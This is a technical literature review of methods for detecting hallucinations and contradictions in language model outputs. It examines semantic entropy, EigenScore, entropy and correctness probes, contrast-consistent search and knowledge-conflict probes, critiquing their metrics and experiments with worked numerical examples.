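A long answer can contain many claims, and an early false claim can lead to more. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that detectors built only on a model's own output probabilities are blind to many of these later errors. The argument compares a model M with a stronger one, O, which serves as a reference. For a possible next token v, their disagreement is

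δ(v) = log p_M(v) − log p_O(v)

Over tokens drawn from M, the average of δ² splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The first part is the square of the average disagreement. It depends partly on M's entropy, since E[δ] equals the cross-entropy between M and O minus the entropy of M. The second part, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much the disagreement varies across possible tokens. Computing it requires O's probabilities, so Chakrabarti concludes that no detector based on M's probabilities alone can measure it.

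The algebra is sound, but a detector can be useful without computing the risk, as long as its score tends to be higher for errors. In tests by Tan and colleagues, asking a model whether its own answer was true reached an AUROC of up to 0.75 on self-consistent errors. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether detectors can identify later errors in a long answer.

In Chakrabarti's experiments, Qwen3 models with thinking mode off wrote long answers to open questions, and a Claude model with web search marked each claim as supported or unsupported. In answers that contained both kinds, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one for the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely for the 8-billion-parameter model. Next-token entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim but fell halfway back within one token, while the risk of another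 unsupported claim took three to five tokens to fall by half.

To test semantic entropy, Chakrabarti compared the first unsupported claim in an answer with the run of unsupported claims immediately after it. For each claim, an entailment model labelled each of 25 other answers to the same prompt as entailing it, contradicting it or neutral. The score was the entropy of these labels.

| Model | Mean score, first unsupported claim | Mean score, unsupported claims that followed |
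|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

The later claims scored 28% to 34% lower, and there were almost four times as many of them (10,900 compared with 2,858). The difference is clear, but it does not show that the detector is unable to identify false claims among them, because the test scored only unsupported claims. If supported claims scored lower still, the detector would still separate true from false. AUROC cannot be calculated without scores for supported claims. Chakrabarti acknowledges that the study does not directly compare detectors on these later claims.

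The score itself is also ambiguous. Suppose the claim is that a bridge opened in 1923.

| What the 25 other answers contain | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| All give 1923 | 0 |
| All give 1932 | 0 |
| None mentions the year | 0 |
| 13 give 1923 and 12 give 1932 | 0.69 |

A claim gets the same score whether every other answer contradicts it or repeats it. The later claims in a long answer may often be details that other answers leave out, so their low scores may come from neutral labels rather than from a model that is confidently wrong. By SelfCheckGPT's reasoning, the same lack of support would be a warning.

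According to Chakrabarti, the model makes the later errors with confidence because it builds on the first false claim. The 25 other answers also start from the prompt, so they do not contain that claim and cannot be used to measure this confidence. Drawing the new samples from just after the first false claim would test this explanation more directly, especially if the comparison included supported claims.

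## Estimating disagreement among answers from hidden states

Semantic entropy typically needs five to ten samples and an entailment model to compare them. Researchers have tried two ways of using hidden states to estimate how much the answers disagree. One keeps the samples but replaces the entailment model with a measure of the distance between the answers' hidden states. The other trains a probe to predict whether samples would disagree, using the hidden states from a single answer or from the question alone.

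### How EigenScore measures spread

*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of the first kind, called EigenScore. The model answers a question ten times, and the program stores one hidden state per answer, taken at the last token in the middle layer. In the paper's tests, this choice worked better than using the earliest or final layers, or averaging over all tokens. Each state is computed from the question and only one answer, so this is separate encoding.

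Let Z be a matrix with K columns, one for each answer's state, and d rows. The covariance matrix is

Σ = Zᵀ J Z, where J = I − (1/d) 1 1ᵀ

Here 1 is a column of d ones, so J subtracts from each state the mean of its own coordinates. The entry in row i and column j of Σ then measures how closely the states of answers i and j vary together. The score is

E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

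where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, and α is 0.001. An eigenvalue measures how far the states extend along one direction. If all the states are nearly aligned, one eigenvalue is large and the others are close to zero, which makes the score low. A higher score means more spread.

If the hidden states of two answers each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the determinant without the α term is 1 − ρ² and the score is ½ ln(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.99 gives a score of −1.96, and a correlation of 0.5 gives −0.14. For two identical answers, the score would be undefined because it requires the logarithm of zero, so the formula adds α, which makes their score −3.11.

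Because the formula squares ρ, a correlation of −0.99 also gives −1.96, so two states that point in opposite directions count as near agreement. This may rarely happen, since states that follow the same question probably share much of their direction, but the score still cannot measure opposition.

### Different wording counts as spread

If a model gives two identically worded answers, their hidden states are identical, so the second adds no new direction and one eigenvalue stays at the floor of 0.001. A new wording usually adds a direction, even if the meaning is the same. The logarithm magnifies small differences, so raising an eigenvalue from 0.001 to 0.01 changes the score as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1.

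Suppose we have two sets of ten model answers to the question "Is the bridge closed on Sundays?" In the first, five answers are exactly "The bridge is closed on Sundays" and five are exactly "The bridge is open on Sundays". In the second, all ten say that it is closed, each in different words. If every state has variance 1 and the states of any two different sentences have a correlation of 0.9, the contradictory set scores −2.33 and the unanimous set scores higher, at −0.80. These figures use base-10 logarithms, which also fit the scores printed in *INSIDE*. Even if the states for "closed" and "open" were uncorrelated, the contradictory set would score only −2.26. Its score stays low because it contains only two distinct sentences, regardless of what the hidden states encode about their meaning.

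Real answers show the same effect. The table gives five of the cases that *INSIDE* reports for LLaMA-7B, with the number of distinct strings among the answers. A score above −1.74, the cut-off that worked best on this dataset, flags the answer as a likely error.

| Question | Sampled answers | Distinct strings | EigenScore | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the most Stanley Cups? | The Detroit Red Wings, every time | 1 | −2.63 | No |
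| What is a good that can replace another good? | "Substitute" or "a substitute" | 2 | −2.40 | No |
| Who said "have you no sense of decency"? | Welch five times, McCarthy four times, Stalin once | 5 | −1.85 | No |
| When did they stop saying mass in Latin? | 1969 nine times in varied wording, 1965 once | 6 | −1.59 | Yes |
| Where does the Highway of Heroes start and end? | Many routes, mostly from or to Toronto | 9 | −1.05 | Yes |

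In all five cases, the number of eigenvalues above the floor equals the number of distinct strings. Two of the answers about the highway differ only in whether "Toronto" and "Ottawa" are capitalized, but still count as two strings.

EigenScore ranks the near-unanimous answers about the Latin mass as more spread out than the answers that name three different men. Semantic entropy gives the opposite order when the answers are grouped by year and by person, with 0.33 nats for the mass and 0.94 for the men. Yet EigenScore was right about correctness in both cases, since Welch did say the line and the reference answer for the mass is "from 1967 onwards". A detector can therefore score well on finding errors while measuring disagreement badly. The two cases are illustrations chosen by the researchers, so they don't show how often this happens.

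The Stanley Cup answer is a self-consistent error (the Montreal Canadiens have won the most Cups), and identical answers always get the lowest possible spread. *INSIDE* clips the highest and lowest 0.2% of activations while the model generates its answers, to make such errors vary. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC for detecting wrong answers by only 0.6 to 1.2 points.

### Length and the grading of answers

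In the original tests, EigenScore detected wrong answers better than average ROUGE-L similarity between samples on three of four datasets, by up to 8.9 points of AUROC. It had no clear advantage on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words. But answers were graded as correct if they resembled the reference in wording or in sentence embedding. A long correct answer can fail this check when the reference is short, and long answers also leave more room for samples to differ in wording. The grading and the detector could therefore both mark a long correct answer as wrong, which would make the detector look better than it is.

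*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) checked this by grading the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with a language-model judge. On 200 answers that people had also graded, agreement with the human grades was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

| Model | Dataset | EigenScore, ROUGE grading | Semantic entropy, ROUGE grading | EigenScore, judge grading | Semantic entropy, judge grading |
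|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | NQ-Open | 0.816 | 0.778 | 0.686 | 0.742 |
| Llama | SQuAD | 0.720 | 0.707 | 0.638 | 0.705 |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.769 | 0.734 | 0.832 |
| Mistral | NQ-Open | 0.873 | 0.836 | 0.669 | 0.729 |
| Mistral | SQuAD | 0.803 | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.701 |
| Mistral | TriviaQA | 0.775 | 0.726 | 0.652 | 0.707 |

EigenScore beat semantic entropy in five of the six settings under ROUGE grading and lost in all six under the judge. The same paper reports that EigenScore correlates with answer length at 0.83 and 0.89. These correlations alone don't prove that length drives the score, because longer answers may also be wrong more often. But when the prompt included five worked examples, which make the format of answers more uniform, EigenScore's average deficit shrank from 0.074 to 0.026 for Llama and from 0.056 to 0.038 for Mistral. This is consistent with variation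 in format adding noise to the score.

So two states can lie far apart because the answers differ in wording or length. It is harder to tell from these results whether they can also lie close together when the answers contradict each other. A suitable test would vary meaning and wording independently, as Frias did for sentence embeddings. Hidden states have one advantage over ordinary sentence embeddings, because the model computes them after processing the question, which may make the disputed detail more prominent.

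Later work has not removed the dependence on length. *D-Score* (2026) examines the hidden states along a single response, based on the idea that they spread over more directions when a false claim conflicts with information in the model. The score cannot exceed the number of tokens, and the paper acknowledges that it may partly reflect differences in text length and complexity.

Results also depend on how researchers implement the method. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable performance but does not guarantee robust gains. Their version of EigenScore, unlike the original in *INSIDE*, averages the token states in the last layer, so its results do not directly test the original method.

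### Predicting disagreement without samples

EigenScore avoids the entailment model but still needs several answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) needs both only during training. For each training question, the model writes one answer by always choosing the most likely token, and the program stores a hidden state. The model then samples ten more answers at temperature 1, and the program computes their semantic entropy in the usual way. A linear probe learns to predict from the stored state whether this entropy is high or low.

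The cut-off between high and low entropy minimises the sum of squared distances between each entropy and its group's mean. For entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9, it falls between 0.3 and 1.6. Training does not require knowing the correct answers, so any collection of questions will do.

The probe reads the hidden state at either the end of the answer or the last token of the question. Computing semantic entropy increases the computation needed to answer a question 5 to 10 times, whereas the probe adds almost none. The question-only version can give its estimate before the model generates any text.

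Across models and datasets, the probes that read the end of the answer separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95, and those that read only the question did slightly worse. The researchers also used the entropy probes to detect wrong answers and compared them with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. The two kinds performed about equally well on datasets used in training. On datasets left out of training, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 2.2 to 10.5 points, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The entropy probes still detected wrong answers less well than semantic entropy computed from sampled answers.

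Disagreement among a model's answers depends on the model itself, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. A probe trained on correctness may therefore learn which topics in its training data the model gets wrong, and that pattern may not hold on other data. An experiment by Kossen and colleagues suggests that their entropy probe tracks the model's uncertainty. With each TriviaQA question, they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data contained no such passages.

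The probe can also use a shortcut. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, its AUROC was very high even in early layers. The researchers think it was recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings and so tend to have low entropy.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) still estimates semantic entropy from sampled answers, but needs 41% fewer samples on average to reach the same performance. *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds entropy probes into a detector for systems that answer from retrieved documents, and reports that using a probe reduces precision by about 10%.

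### Mistakes in the training labels

An entropy probe reads hidden states, but its training labels come from an entailment model that compares the text of answers. If the entailment model makes random mistakes, the probe can average many of them out and may be more reliable than any single label. But the probe can learn systematic mistakes. If the entailment model regularly treats "1932" and "May 1932" as different answers, questions that invite such differences get high-entropy labels, and the probe learns to predict high entropy for them even though the answers are compatible.

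The opposite problem can arise with yes-or-no questions. If a model answers five times that a bridge is open and five times that it is closed, the answers clearly contradict each other, but their entropy is only 0.69 nats. In a collection of open-ended questions where entropy often exceeds 1.5 nats, the cut-off may well be above 0.69, and the probe would then learn to treat this even split as agreement.

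Self-consistent errors always get the same low-entropy label as stable correct answers. Tan and colleagues trained probes on correctness and found that hidden states contain some information that separates the two, but training on entropy does not train a probe to use it.

*Transferable and Efficient Non-Factual Content Detection* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINOSE, a method that labels individual answers instead of questions. Llama 2 7B writes the training questions from a few examples and answers each one nine times. It then compares each answer with the others in seven rounds, with different examples in the prompt, and marks each pair as consistent, neutral or non-consistent. An answer counts as true if the majority of these verdicts are consistent, and as false if the majority are non-consistent. Neutral verdicts count as abstentions, and PINOSE discards comparisons on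 which no label gets more than half the votes.

This avoids one weakness of semantic entropy, which treats neutral and contradictory pairs alike. An answer that only adds a compatible detail doesn't have to be labeled false. But the procedure can mislabel every answer when the majority is wrong. If seven of nine answers give the bridge's opening year as 1923 and two correctly give 1932, it labels the seven true and the two false.

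The probe is a small neural network trained on 20,000 of these labelled answers. Its input is the last token's hidden state in the middle layer. The table compares it with SelfCheckGPT's entailment version and with SAPLMA, a probe trained on human labels of true and false statements. The scores are AUROCs, in percent, for separating correct from incorrect answers. The last two columns give the seconds each method takes per answer.

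| Test set | PINOSE | SelfCheckGPT | SAPLMA | PINOSE, seconds | SelfCheckGPT, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.4 | 77.4 | 69.7 | 0.024 | 2.53 |
| TriviaQA | 83.9 | 76.9 | 69.3 | 0.023 | 2.21 |
| WebQuestions | 83.3 | 77.4 | 75.6 | 0.024 | 2.05 |

PINOSE was about 85 to 105 times as fast, not counting the time spent building its training data. Neither PINOSE nor SAPLMA had trained on questions from these datasets. On a test set of statements like those in SAPLMA's training data, SAPLMA scored 90.2 and PINOSE scored 86.6.

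Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain over SelfCheckGPT to evaluating "the consistency of internal representations". But the probe reads one state from one answer and does not compare it with any other, and the only comparison took place earlier, between texts.

Their results also suggest that the probe need not measure a model's own uncertainty. They trained a probe on the hidden states of Mistral 7B, using data that Llama 2 7B had generated and labelled. It scored 81.3 on Natural Questions, where the answers under test also came from Llama. When Mistral judged the consistency of the training answers instead, the score was 81.4. The probe here uses one model's hidden states to assess another model's answer, much like the verifier of Tan and colleagues.

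### DRIFT and the move to correctness labels

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on the hidden states of one intermediate layer to predict whether the model's answer is correct, instead of predicting disagreement among answers. GPT-4o supplies the labels by comparing one answer per question with a reference answer. Although the title is short for "Detecting Representational Inconsistencies for Factual Truthfulness", the method doesn't compare representations with one another.

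The researchers hypothesize that intermediate layers contain signals of confidence that fade in the last layers, where the model prepares to output the next token. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC on WebQuestions peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then declined. This fits the hypothesis, but a probe's accuracy at a layer shows only how easily the probe can extract the information it uses, and that information may not express confidence.

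The probe detected errors better than semantic entropy in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets when it had access to the answer, and in 11 of them when it had only the question. The comparison favours the probe because it had trained on correctness labels from the same dataset, whereas semantic entropy uses no such training. When the researchers fixed the layer and tested the probe on datasets it had not trained on, AUROCs were mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 with only the question and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer included.

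The success of the question-only version also shows that predicting this target is very different from detecting contradictions. The probe runs before any answer exists, so it gives every answer to a question the same score and cannot distinguish a sample that gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 from one that gives 1923. It can still predict errors well by recognising the kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong.

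Bhatnagar and colleagues say their method detects uncertainty and cannot detect errors caused by false training data or faulty reasoning, but they did not test these two kinds of error separately. The limit on errors from false training data may be less strict than they suggest. Tan and colleagues' correctness probes did much better than chance on errors that a model repeated in every sample, and some of those errors may come from false training data.

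## Probes for truth, error and conflict in hidden states

A probe learns to predict whatever its training labels describe, so two probes that read the same hidden states may measure different things. Researchers have trained probes to predict whether a statement is true, whether a model's own answer is wrong, and whether texts in a prompt conflict.

| Target | Training label | Example of a positive case |
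|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether a statement matches the facts, whoever wrote it | "The bridge opened in 1932" |
| Error | Whether the model's own answer fails to match a reference | The model answers 1923 |
| Conflict | Whether two texts cannot both be true | One text gives 1923 and another gives 1941 |

Both texts in the last row are false, so a probe can detect their conflict even if the hidden state contains nothing about the actual date. In fiction there may be no fact to check, but a story can still contradict itself, for example by saying at the start that Jack has been bald for ten years and ending with him getting a haircut.

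### Building a contradiction detector from a truth probe

A truth probe scores one statement at a time. To detect contradictions with it, a system could score each output and flag a pair of incompatible claims if both score as true. This takes four steps:

1. Reduce each output to a claim, with pronouns and dates filled in.
2. Check that the two claims concern the same thing and cannot both be true.
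3. Score each claim with the probe.
4. Flag the pair if both scores exceed a cut-off.

Step 2 already detects contradictions, and truth scores cannot replace it. The table shows why, using the example of a bridge that opened in 1932 and is closed on Sundays.

| First claim | Second claim | Truth values | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed on Sundays | Opened in 1932 | True, true | No |
| Closed on Sundays | Open on Sundays | True, false | Yes |
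| Closed on Sundays | Opened in 1923 | True, false | No |
| Opened in 1923 | Opened in 1941 | False, false | Yes |
| Open on Sundays | Opened in 1923 | False, false | No |

Two true claims never contradict each other, but a pair with at least one false claim may or may not. If a probe scores two incompatible claims as true, it has misclassified at least one of them.

If a rule flags two incompatible claims only when a probe scores both as true, a better probe will flag fewer contradictions. Suppose one claim in each pair is true and the probe's mistakes on the two claims are independent. If the probe scores 90% of true claims and 20% of false claims as true, the rule flags 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of pairs. If a better probe scores 95% of true claims and 5% of false claims as true, the rule flags only 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%.

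Truth scores are more useful once another method has found the contradiction. If one claim scores high and the other low, a system can keep the higher-scoring one. If both score high, the system needs other evidence to choose between them. This works only if scores are comparable between answers of different length and wording, and if the cut-off between high and low suits the subject.

If a probe tracked what the model tends to assert instead of what is true, two high scores would show that the model tends to assert both claims. A probe trained on human labels of truth is not designed to detect this, because it learns to reproduce the labels even where the model's outputs disagree with them.

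### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced a method in 2022 that needs no truth labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements, such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green", without indicating which one is true. The probe assigns a probability p⁺ to the first statement and p⁻ to the second, and training minimises the average of

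L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Without the confidence loss, a probe could reach a total loss of zero by giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
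| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The loss is more than twice as high when the probe gives both statements high scores, at (p⁺, p⁻) = (0.9, 0.8), as when it gives both low scores, at (0.1, 0.2). A later version replaces the second term with the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which makes the loss 0.50 for both pairs. In either version, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", so researchers have to settle that with other information, such as a few labelled examples.

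Researchers must give CCS pairs of opposite statements before training starts, so it does not discover contradictions. It is also a poor basis for the rule that flags two high scores, because training penalises high scores for both statements in a pair.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

The formula does not refer to truth, so a probe can reach zero loss using any property that exactly one statement in each pair has, by giving 1 to the statement with the property and 0 to the other. Subtracting the average hidden state of each group removes a difference that is the same in every pair, such as a "not" that always appears in the second statement, but not a property that belongs to the first statement in some pairs and the second in others. In a 2023 paper separate from their work on semantic entropy, Farquhar and co-authors proved that CCS can find features other than truth and demonstrated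 it in experiments.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined why CCS works on some datasets and fails on others. They trained CCS probes on hidden states from layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, with 30 random starting points for each of nine datasets. When the probes read the token that gives the answer, five datasets had average accuracies of 87% to 100%, with almost no variation between runs. On SNLI the average was 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points, and on RTE, another entailment dataset, it was 54%, close to guessing.

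They then removed one term of the loss at a time on the five reliable datasets. The confidence loss alone still gave accuracies of 81% to 100%, but the consistency loss alone gave only 60% to 70%. This is surprising because the method's logical idea is in the consistency loss. Accuracy did not recover when they used other means to rule out the trivial solution of 0.5 for every statement, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent that solution.

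Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe can satisfy the consistency loss by using a direction along which the hidden states barely vary. Every statement then gets a probability near 0.5, so each pair adds up to 1 even though the probe hasn't found any feature. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with more variation. They conclude that what matters is relative consistency, meaning that the two statements in a pair should lie far apart on opposite sides.

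One of their two formulations measures this directly. Let xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ be the centred hidden states of pair i, and θ a direction of length 1. Up to a constant factor, the best θ minimises

Σᵢ (θ·xᵢ⁺)(θ·xᵢ⁻)

A pair at positions 2 and −2 along θ contributes −4, a pair at 0.1 and −0.1 contributes −0.01, and a pair at 2 and 2 contributes +4. The sum is a quadratic function of θ, so the θ that minimizes it is an eigenvector of a matrix computed from the pairs, and the method needs no random starting point. The other eigenvectors give further directions, and their eigenvalues measure how strongly each one separates the pairs.

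This method matched the accuracy of CCS on datasets where CCS was reliable. On the other datasets, its accuracy fell between those of CCS's worst and best runs. A single large eigenvalue suggests that the pairs differ in one main feature, but the eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects that ask for the more plausible of two options, the top direction predicted the right choice only 53% of the time. In the strongest examples along it, the two options differed in sentiment. After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", the option "I confronted him" scored 2.3 and "I smiled at him" scored −2.9. The second direction predicted the right choice 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run at 68%. The hidden states contained information about plausibility, but sentiment satisfied the objective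 better.

Researchers can tell from the eigenvalues that their pairs differ in several ways, but not which features differ. Schouten and Bloem needed COPA's labels to find out which direction predicted plausibility. In another test, on statements about cities, they found three directions, for the truth of the statement, the truth of the statement without its negation, and whether it contained a negation. Adding "not" to a sentence can therefore move its hidden state along more than one direction.

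### Probing for conflict itself

A passage in a prompt can clash with what a model learned in training. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, first asked models questions without a passage to find the answers stored in their weights. They then supplied a passage that supported either the stored answer or a different one. A linear probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether the passage supported the stored answer.

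In Llama 3 8B, the probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers. The signal appeared around layer 8 and peaked at layer 14, where accuracy reached about 90%. The main dataset, NQSwap, creates conflicts by replacing a name in the passage. The new name may fit badly with the surrounding text, so some of the signal could come from that mismatch. The chance-level accuracy in early layers suggests that the probe does not simply recognise particular words, but this is weak evidence because the state at the last token gathers information from the passage only gradually.

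In this experiment, only one of the two conflicting claims is in the prompt. The probe could help check an answer against what the same model would say unaided, but the experiment does not test whether the probe can compare two written outputs.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) joined a source text to a possible next sentence and ran a separate "observer" model on the combined text. A linear probe then used the observer's hidden state at the final full stop to predict whether the source supported the sentence. The researchers also built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 examples based on short stories. The first sentence of each story establishes a fact, such as that a character is bald, and the last sentence either fits that fact or contradicts it.

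With Gemma 2 9B as observer, the probe had an F1 score of 0.75 on ContraTales. A detector based on word overlap scored 0.66, one that looked for new names scored 0.55, and Lookback Lens, which measures how much attention goes to the source, scored 0.48. These gaps are hard to interpret because flagging every example would score 0.67 if half of them were contradictions, which is about the same as word overlap and only 0.08 below the probe. In the same paper's separate comparison of layers, the best layers scored 0.70 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.84 in the 27-billion-parameter version, so the larger model provides stronger evidence.

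The main comparison also leaves out entailment models and language-model judges, so the probe's advantage over word overlap might come from joint reading alone.

The probe scored 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries, but the errors in those sets came from a language model told to invent a detail not in the article. Such a detail is unsupported but need not contradict anything. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that sentences generated this way may have telltale patterns. The probe transferred well between the two sets, but this does not rule out such patterns, because the same procedure generated the false details in both.

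Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of conflict in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. In September 2026 they released 5,781 prompts, each with several pieces of evidence, covering six types of conflict. They made a consistent version of each prompt, then trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish the two versions. In the middle to late layers, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 for most types of conflict. GPT-OSS-20B showed similar patterns.

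| Type | What differs | Can all the evidence be true? | How the consistent version was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Some evidence is accurate and some is false | No | Keep only accurate evidence |
| Inferential | Evidence leads to different conclusions | Sometimes | Remove the conflicting line of reasoning |
| Perspective | Evidence supports opposing stances | Sometimes | Keep one stance |
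| Temporal | Facts held at different times | Yes | Keep one point in time |
| Granularity | Answers differ in how specific they are | Yes | Keep one level of detail |
| Ambiguity | People or things share a name | Yes | Keep one of them |

In half of these types, the texts differ but are compatible. One ambiguity example combines a text about the musician Peter Cusack with a text about a rugby league player of the same name. The texts do not contradict each other, so a probe that separates this prompt from one about the musician alone has detected mixed evidence. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts were also the types that became easy to detect in the earliest layers.

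The researchers made the consistent versions mostly by removing evidence, so these versions tend to be shorter and contain fewer passages, and a probe could use either cue. For some of the inferential conflicts, GPT-5 had written the removed text, which could be another cue. A stricter control would remove a compatible passage of similar length from the conflicting version, so that both contained the same amount of evidence.

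Length does not seem to be the whole explanation. The AUROC stayed close to 0.5 for news articles that report the same event from different political viewpoints, even though the researchers removed articles there too. It was high for a debate dataset in which the evidence openly affirms or denies the same claim. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of reasoning steps needed to notice the conflict, but the two datasets also differ in style and subject, so the comparison does not isolate that cause. Still, the train example needs an extra reasoning step, and these results give little reason to expect a probe to catch it reliably.

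In both O'Neill and colleagues' experiment and this one, the model read the conflicting texts together. The results therefore support using probes to detect conflict when the model reads both texts together, but they do not show that contradictions can be found by storing a hidden state for each answer and comparing the stored states.

### Transfer between tasks

A probe may score well on held-out examples from its training dataset by relying on features specific to that dataset. Testing it on other tasks gives a better idea of what it has learned.

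Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied error probes in four models on ten datasets. The probes' performance depended heavily on which token's hidden state they read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", probing worked better at the end of "Hartford" than at the end of the sentence. For Mistral 7B Instruct, moving the probe from the last token to the end of the exact answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics problems.

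A probe applied at the end of the TriviaQA question, before the model began to answer, scored 0.76. As with DRIFT, the probe therefore partly detects how likely the model is to fail on the question, whatever it answers.

The probes transferred only between tasks that required similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks they did no better than scores based on the model's output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth instead of a universal one.

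Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues looked for a geometric reason in *Correctness Is a Direction* (October 2026). For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from the hidden state of the right one, then averaged these differences to get a direction. A new answer's score is the dot product of its normalised hidden state with this direction.

They also tried subtracting the state for an empty answer instead of a wrong one. The resulting direction was much more consistent from question to question but far worse at picking right answers. For Gemma 2 2B, it chose correctly on 27.6% of the four-option science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 66.5% for the direction based on wrong answers. It mostly captured whether an answer was present, so a direction's consistency across questions doesn't show that it tracks correctness.

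The researchers computed separate directions for science questions, school biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most pairs had cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17, and the highest was 0.31. The researchers take this as evidence that models represent different kinds of correctness separately.

The low cosines partly reflect noise, because two estimates from 50 examples each would not align perfectly even if they measured the same thing. Comparing directions from two halves of one dataset would show how high the cosine can get with this much noise. The transfer tests are more direct evidence. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the model's most probable answer.

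| Test | Direction from | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Science questions | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history | Science questions | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | Science questions | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Science questions | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The science direction raised accuracy on other factual subjects but lowered it on sentence completion. Sentence completion is an imperfect test of transfer, since a direction computed from that task's own examples also lowered accuracy for two of the three models. TruthfulQA gives clearer evidence about transfer because a suitable direction existed for it, and the science direction provided only part of that direction's benefit.

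How well a direction works depends on the format of the answers as well as their subject. When Armstrong's group used the science direction to choose among five freely written answers to TriviaQA questions, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for taking the model's most likely answer. Perfect choices would have given 46.7%. The researchers attribute the poor result to the mismatch between the short answers used to define the direction and the longer ones the model wrote.

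These results matter for any contradiction detector that scores outputs separately. On ARC-Challenge itself, the direction for Qwen 2.5 1.5B separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.693. The averages and spread that Armstrong and colleagues report imply that a cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages would count about 64% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones as true. If the scores were independent, a right and a wrong answer to the same question would both count as true about 23% of the time. A system that flagged only those pairs would miss more than three quarters of the contradictions, even on the data that suits the direction best.

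### Whether the model uses a probed direction

A probe can read information that the model does not use, as in Dai and Fan's counting experiment. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe what happens.

O'Neill and colleagues added their probe's direction to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B as it summarised news articles. Strengthening the direction raised the share of summaries that a GPT-4.1 judge marked as hallucinated to 86%. With the strongest steering in the opposite direction, the share was 35%, but 84% of the summaries were repetitive. Repetitive passages also scored lowest when the researchers ran a probe on a million passages of unrelated text.

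The direction therefore affects what the model writes, but it may distinguish new from repeated material more than supported from contradicted claims. A probe that treats repetition as a sign of support could miss a contradiction that changes only one word.

Yang and colleagues call the separability of their prompts "latent awareness" of conflict, but they did not test whether the model uses the directions their probes found. They improved answers by changing hidden states along a different direction, computed from how the model processed each piece of evidence alone, to make models rely less on the first piece. Without this change, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 20% to 28% of the questions on the three conflict types that had a definite answer, so hidden states can contain readable information about a conflict even when the model handles it badly.

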